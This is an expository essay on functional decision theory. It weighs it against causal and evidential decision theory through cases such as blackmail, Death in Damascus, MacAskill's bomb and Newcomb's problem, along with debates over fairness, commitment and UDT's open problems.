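Every agent described so far loses money on some problem, and in most cases someone has argued that the loss doesn't count against it. That defence needs a rule about which losses do count. In *Functional Decision Theory*, which presented the successor to TDT, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed comparing theories by how much their followers win on fair problems. They expected their own theory to do at least as well as any rival.

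### A theory judged by what it earns

An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and asks which output of that function would lead to the best outcome. If x is the agent's situation, including what it has observed, the value of act a is

F(a) = Σ P(o | do(FDT(x) = a)) × U(o), summed over the outcomes o.

As in TDT, an FDT agent supposes that its decision function gives a different output, not just that it acts differently, so anything else that computes or predicts the function changes too. Under this supposition, even what the agent has observed can change. Suppose a blackmailer demands $1,000, threatens damage of $1,000,000, and writes only to people she predicts will pay. An FDT agent holding her letter supposes that FDT refuses in this situation, and concludes that the letter would probably never have come.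 If she mistakenly writes to a refuser with probability e, refusing costs e × $1,000,000 on average and paying costs $1,000, so the agent refuses if e is below 0.1%. In this respect FDT resembles UDT more than TDT, and Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that selects whole policies.

Their sharpest criticism of CDT uses a case called Death in Damascus. Death tells a traveller in Damascus that he will come for her tomorrow. He predicts people perfectly and has already written down the city where he will look. Survival is worth $1,000,000 to her, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. Under FDT she accepts that Death will be wherever she goes, so she stays and saves the $1,000. Under CDT she treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so whichever city she expects to choose, the other looks safer. If she follows a procedure of Joyce's, she settles on a 50.05% probability of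 staying. She then values each option at $500,500, although she knows she will die in either city.

Someone then offers to sell her, for $1, a truly random coin that Death cannot predict. Choosing by the coin would give her a real 50% chance of survival. Using CDT, she calculates that the coin is also worth $500,500, so she won't spend the dollar. Schwarz replies in *On Functional Decision Theory* that most causal decision theorists don't accept that their theory gets such cases wrong.

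Yudkowsky and Soares grant that no theory wins everywhere, since a mind reader could pay people for following EDT. They therefore count only problems that the agent is not mistaken about and in which "the outcome depends only on the agent's behavior in the dilemma at hand". They had not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses.

A footnote describes a difficult case, a game that punishes every player who acts as a copy of a certain FDT agent would act. That FDT agent always loses and a CDT agent may win, although the payoff depends only on what the player does. The footnote calls this game unfair to the FDT agent and suggests comparing the FDT agent's result with a CDT agent's result in a game that punishes acting as a copy of that CDT agent would. But its authors know of no general way to match up such pairs of games.

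### Good acts and good dispositions

Suppose a person can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and nothing like this will happen again. Under functional decision theory (FDT), the victim should refuse, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane because the victim has already been blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. He adds that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

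In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) described a case in which the agent has more to lose. The agent faces two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will slowly burn the agent to death if it takes that box. The right one is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and planted the bomb only if she expected it to take the right box. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying she predicted the agent would take the right box. Nobody else is alive, and the agent will never face another predictor.

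| What the agent does on seeing a bomb | Predictor correct | Predictor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the left box | no bomb, pays nothing | burns to death |
| Takes the right box | sees the bomb, pays $100 | no bomb, pays nothing |

If avoiding the fire is worth B dollars, the expected cost is B divided by a trillion trillion in the first row and almost exactly $100 in the second. FDT therefore recommends the left box unless B is above 10^26. MacAskill thinks this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, a principle he believes any decision theory should respect. Under this principle, an agent that knows the state of the world and what each act will bring should choose the act that brings the most.

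Demski replied in a comment on MacAskill's critique that one should judge a choice by the probabilities that define the problem. He argued that, on those probabilities, almost nobody who would take the left box sees a bomb, and that the rare exception no more discredits the choice than losing at odds of a trillion trillion to one makes a bet foolish. A commenter from MIRI offered an example with lower stakes. A predictor bets $2 against your $1 on a fair coin, but pays when you win only if it predicts that you would have paid after losing. If you would pay after losing, you gain an average of 50 cents per bet. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, you should refuse to pay after losing, so the predictor doesn't pay you when you win either. Others pointed out that the principle also rules out paying the driver in Parfit's desert.

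These replies show that certain dispositions are good to have, which MacAskill doesn't deny. Showing that the resulting acts are rational also requires the premise that an act is rational if it comes from the best disposition, which he rejects.

Wei Dai found a version of the bomb case that he thought succeeded against UDT, at least for human beings. If the simulated agent saw no bomb, UDT also recommends the right box to an agent that sees one. If the simulated agent saw a bomb too, an agent that sees one can't tell whether it is the simulation. A selfish person could reason that if she is the simulation, nothing she does matters, and if she is real, the left box will kill her, so she should take the right one. A UDT agent can't reason this way, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world and can't single out anyone in them as "me". Dai thought this was a problem for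 applying UDT to people, who plausibly care about themselves in this way, but not for designing an AI.

Which theory's followers win more also depends on which people are compared. Followers of CDT do better among people who have already received a blackmail letter, while followers of FDT do better among everyone who might receive one. In the discussion under his review, Schwarz favours comparing results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how people came to face them, but concedes that he can't prove this is the right comparison.

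His own example, Procreation, is awkward for FDT on either count. A man knows that having children would make his life miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might never have been born, and he would rather live miserably than not at all. So under FDT he has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent in his place has none and lives well. One reader replied that FDT agents gain their existence, because nobody would be there to choose if everyone in the family line had refused. But any living person who chooses not to have children does well in this case, whatever their theory, so it is hard to exclude the case on the grounds that a predictor is prejudiced.

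### Which systems run the same procedure?

FDT requires an agent to suppose that a mathematical function has an output it does not have. Schwarz notes that when mathematicians suppose something false, they accept whatever follows from it, including contradictions. On that approach, supposing that FDT recommended taking both boxes would imply both that box B is empty and that it contains a million dollars. This is the same problem as "A = 10 → U = 0". Schwarz also asks whether, if FDT in fact gives one answer to problem P and another to problem Q, supposing a different answer to P would change the answer to Q. If it would, an agent might choose badly in one problem for the sake of a gain in the other.

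Demski considered the difficulty serious enough to rule out the approach if any other approach could avoid it. He doubted that any could, because a program that can prove things about its own acts also causes trouble for EDT and CDT. He also cited modal UDT, where the possibilities the agent considers come from what PA can't refute, as evidence that the idea can be made exact in at least one setting.

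Other objections concern which kinds of predictor give FDT a reason to take one box. MacAskill imagines a predictor that knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Nothing in it resembles the agent's reasoning, so FDT apparently recommends taking both boxes. He thinks this gives up the intuition that made one-boxing attractive, which did not depend on how the predictor worked. Several commenters happily accepted the recommendation, since a Scot who takes both boxes does not change what the predictor believes about Scots. Demski was less comfortable with it and agreed that FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes more often than its supporters would like.

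MacAskill then imagines a series of cases that begins with a mere physical cause of both the choice and the money, such as a gene, and gradually turns it into a full predictor. At some point, a tiny physical change must switch FDT's advice. Commenters answered that every rule for picking the best option has such switches. For example, a one-cent price rise can make someone choose a different hotel. The comparison is not quite fair, because the two hotels are almost equally good at that point, whereas FDT's estimate of the gain from one-boxing would jump from minus $1,000 to $999,000.

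There is a better answer if the agent is unsure whether the forecast depends on its procedure. If the agent assigns probability p to the forecast depending on it, and the forecast is perfect in that case, the expected gain from one-boxing rather than two-boxing is p × 1,000,000 − 1,000. This gain rises smoothly with p and turns positive above p = 0.001. But the agent can only be uncertain in this way if there is a fact about whether the forecast depends on its procedure.

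MacAskill denies that there is an objective fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly where ours doesn't. If the sign means there what it means here, the calculator computes the negative of each sum, but if people there read a number with the sign as positive and one without it as negative, it computes the same sums as ours. The physical process is the same under both readings, so whether the two calculators run the same algorithm depends on how we interpret their symbols. One commenter replied that a predictor's simulation could answer "deux boîtes" where the agent answers "two boxes", and that nobody would have trouble matching the two answers, which is the match that matters for the payoff.

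This works for the translated answer, but MacAskill also worries that most accounts of computation let a physical system run very many algorithms at once. If part of the American economy matched the agent's algorithm under some reading, then supposing that the algorithm had a different output would mean supposing a different economy too. Demski accepted that a good account must exclude such matches and that nobody has one. He expects to need such an account anyway, because he thinks that whether an organism suffers depends on which computations occur in it. The LessWrong post *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* similarly demands that people who work on these theories state what they assume about reality. Dai replied there that his first post on UDT had done so.

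### Is "fair" chosen to suit the theory?

Schwarz argues that "depends" in the quoted definition of fairness means something different under each theory. If it means evidential dependence, EDT often wins. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome depends not only on the player's choice but also on the contents of box B, which the player can't control. FDT does best only if "depends" has the meaning it has in FDT. MacAskill adds that doing best in a class of problems is a weak recommendation for a theory if nobody can define the class or say why it matters.

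Fallenstein's formal definition from 2014 partly answers this. Under it, a problem is fair if one can prove that agents who act alike get the same outcome, so the definition doesn't mention causes, evidence or any particular theory. But it also counts evil problems as fair, which Yudkowsky and Soares don't want. The game in their footnote is one of these, so they have to rely on intuition to call it unfair.

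Demski proposed restating the claim in terms of single-player games. Such a game is a tree of moves and chance events, with a payoff at the end of each branch. The tree doesn't include the player's decision theory, so no problem written in this form can penalize a player for using a particular theory. UDT picks the strategy with the highest expected payoff over the whole tree, judged from the start, so no strategy does better by that measure. A two-boxer can still object to representing a predictor in such a tree, because this treats the predictor's forecast as if the player had made a move there.

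### Paying to become an alphabetizer

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a predictor that, like the one in the Alphabetical Box, rewards only alphabetizers. Suppose the reward is $1,000,000 and alphabetizing costs the agent $20,000 on every other decision. Then permanently adopting the rule is worthwhile if the agent will make fewer than 50 other decisions.

This is a reason to adopt the alphabetizing rule, but hardly anybody thinks it supports alphabetizing as a theory of rational choice. A two-boxer can treat Newcomb's problem in the same way. The CDT agent that would pay $999,000 at 6 a.m. to become a one-boxer has a reason to become one, but it doesn't follow that taking one box at 8 a.m. is rational.

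Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the cases differ because agents choose their acts but may have no say in which procedure they implement. This reply is inadequate for programs that can edit themselves, since rewriting oneself can be one of the available acts, as in the milder Alphabetical Box.

A more convincing difference is that an agent can earn the million in Newcomb's problem while still choosing whatever it calculates to be best, as long as it treats the forecast as one of the things its decision determines, whereas in the original Alphabetical Box it has to stop calculating. So the willingness to pay shows that a CDT agent could keep its goal and its method of comparing outcomes and change only what it imagines when it compares them. It doesn't show this about maximising in general. Whether the agent *ought* to imagine something else is still disputed.

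Even this difference has limits. Yudkowsky and Soares write that Newcomb's predictor doesn't care how or why you take one box, "so long as you one-box predictably". But predictability is a property of the procedure, as the agents that took one box and found it empty show. If the predictor can forecast everyone equally well, the problem rewards only the act. A weaker predictor rewards agents for being easy to predict, and an agent might reasonably pay to become more predictable.

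### A theory of commitments or of choices

Much of the disagreement may come from the two sides answering different questions. In MacAskill's chess analogy, checkmate decides who wins, but "don't bring your queen out too early" is more useful advice during play. He takes CDT and EDT as standards for judging acts, and FDT as an answer to which procedure an agent should run. If so, he says, the theories are not rivals. His own proposal, global CDT, applies CDT's standard separately to acts, characters, rules and anything else. Under global CDT, it can be right to be a person who cooperates even though each act of defecting is also right.

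Some forum members now call FDT and its relatives "commitment theory" for similar reasons. On this reading, the agent is keeping a commitment that it would have been good to make, so its taking the box with the bomb can be explained without calling the act rational. This fits the claim by FDT's developers, Yudkowsky and Soares, that an FDT agent always acts as it would have committed itself to act.

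Schwarz's post *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes students who reason in this way. Many of his one-boxers would take one box even if both boxes were transparent, because they think of themselves as committing to it. EDT does not recommend one-boxing in that case. Schwarz agrees that anyone who can commit before the prediction should do so. But in his view a binding commitment turns the future self into an automaton that carries out the plan, so there is no later decision for a theory to assess. Likewise, a parent who installs the alphabetizer's rule makes an excellent choice, but following the rule afterwards involves no further choice.

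In the review, Schwarz also suggests a different way to get agents that resist blackmail. A designer could build a CDT agent that would rather be ruined than give in, or one that cares about its twin's prison sentence as much as its own. For such agents, refusing the blackmailer and cooperating with the twin are the acts with the best consequences. They would still take both boxes from Newcomb's predictor, but Schwarz thinks almost nobody meets such a predictor.

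Commitments chosen by CDT's standard do not reproduce all of FDT's recommendations, because they can only influence later predictions. If the predictor copied the agent's code at 7 a.m. and the agent first hears of the problem at 8, a CDT agent sees no benefit in committing to anything, while an FDT agent takes one box. An account on which the agent keeps to the commitments it *would* have made before any of the events it knows about does recommend taking one box. But defenders of that account must explain why an agent should be bound by commitments it never made.

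Barnett tries to keep CDT's idea of dependence while still getting the million that one-boxers win. In policy-based CDT, an agent evaluates policies by their causal consequences, including their effect on predictors and simulations, and at certain times declines to take its observations into account. Barnett presents it as a theory of ideal rational choice, and separates that from the question of what to program into an AI. Someone deciding what to program may set aside a problem because no AI will ever face it, but that is not a reason to leave it out of a theory of ideal choice. By that standard, Schwarz's remark that Newcomb's problem practically never arises is a good point about AI design but doesn't defend CDT as an ideal.

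Demski does not think separating the questions rules out FDT. Like Yudkowsky, he counts it against a theory if its followers would prefer to use a different theory on later problems, and he applies this objection to EDT too. He wants the best procedure, the best policy and the best act to be consistent.

### What UDT's developers think now

Dai is less confident, and writes in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) that he isn't sure UDT is even on the right track. He thinks MIRI may have been wrong to present FDT as a clear advance, and could have said instead that philosophers used to have one large open problem and now have many. His list of problems includes the selfish values from the bomb case, races between agents that each try to commit first, and the question of how humans, who don't know their own source code, could work out whose decisions are linked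 to theirs.

One item bears directly on winnings. Suppose that most people follow TDT, a share c of them follow CDT, and nobody can tell who is who. They meet in random pairs for a single Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs from Dai's three-program example (5 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, 6 and 0 if only one defects). The TDT agents cooperate as long as c is below 0.8. On average

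a TDT agent gets 5 × (1 − c)

a CDT agent gets 6 × (1 − c) + 1 × c, which is exactly 1 more.

Two players who make the same move get the same average payoff, whatever their theory, so the rules do not discriminate against TDT. Yet the CDT agents always get more than the TDT agents. If the TDT agents defected as well, everyone would get 1. Ranking the theories by their winnings gives opposite results depending on whether one compares individuals within this population or whole populations that follow a single theory.

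Demski has continued to look for a standard that does not compare agents with one another. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when an agent would choose to leave its own design alone. They describe a policy as a list of responses to observations. Some acts are rewrites, which force particular responses later. For any policy that contains rewrites, they construct an equivalent policy without them. Under this second policy, the agent only pretends to rewrite itself, in a way that looks the same from outside, and then chooses the responses that the rewrite would have forced.

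Demski and colleagues assume fairness, meaning that a policy in which the agent rewrites its own code has the same expected utility as the equivalent policy without rewrites. A UDT1.1 agent, which picks the best whole policy, therefore never strictly prefers one with rewrites. In Newcomb's problem, for example, rewriting oneself at 6 a.m. to take one box is worth no more than leaving one's code alone and taking one box. The assumption fails in the original Alphabetical Box, so the theorem doesn't apply there. A parent who pretends to install the rule and then takes box A behaves exactly like one who installs it, but loses the child. Demski and colleagues accept that some such assumption is unavoidable, since an environment could otherwise punish agents for keeping their design.

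Another reason they find this first theorem unsatisfying is that a single calculation fixes every response in advance, so the agent never has to trust a later self whose choice it can't foresee. UDT 1.0, the original version, chooses one response at a time, so it does have to trust its later self. They first prove the result for UDT 1.0 under an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable", that the agent never falls into a coordination trap, such as asking for $10 because it expects its other self to do so.

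A further theorem lets the agent reason about its own rule without knowing which act the rule will produce. But each rewrite may change only one response, and the agent must already have an accurate or optimistic estimate of how good its later choice will be. In the paper's analogy, this is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

The remaining obstacle is that an agent's earliest beliefs are a poor guide, which was also a problem for Demski's 2017 method of choosing policies early. Demski and colleagues use a version of Counterfactual Mugging, with stakes of $10 and $100 and a coin of unknown bias, to show when a UDT agent can safely use what it learns. The agent first watches some practice tosses. If Omega bases its forecast on what the agent would do after seeing those same tosses, the agent should use them and pay only if it estimates the chance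 of heads at less than 10/11. If Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and pay. Demski and colleagues would like an agent to treat the results of its own calculations in the same way, but they have not found a satisfactory definition of what an agent observes when it calculates.
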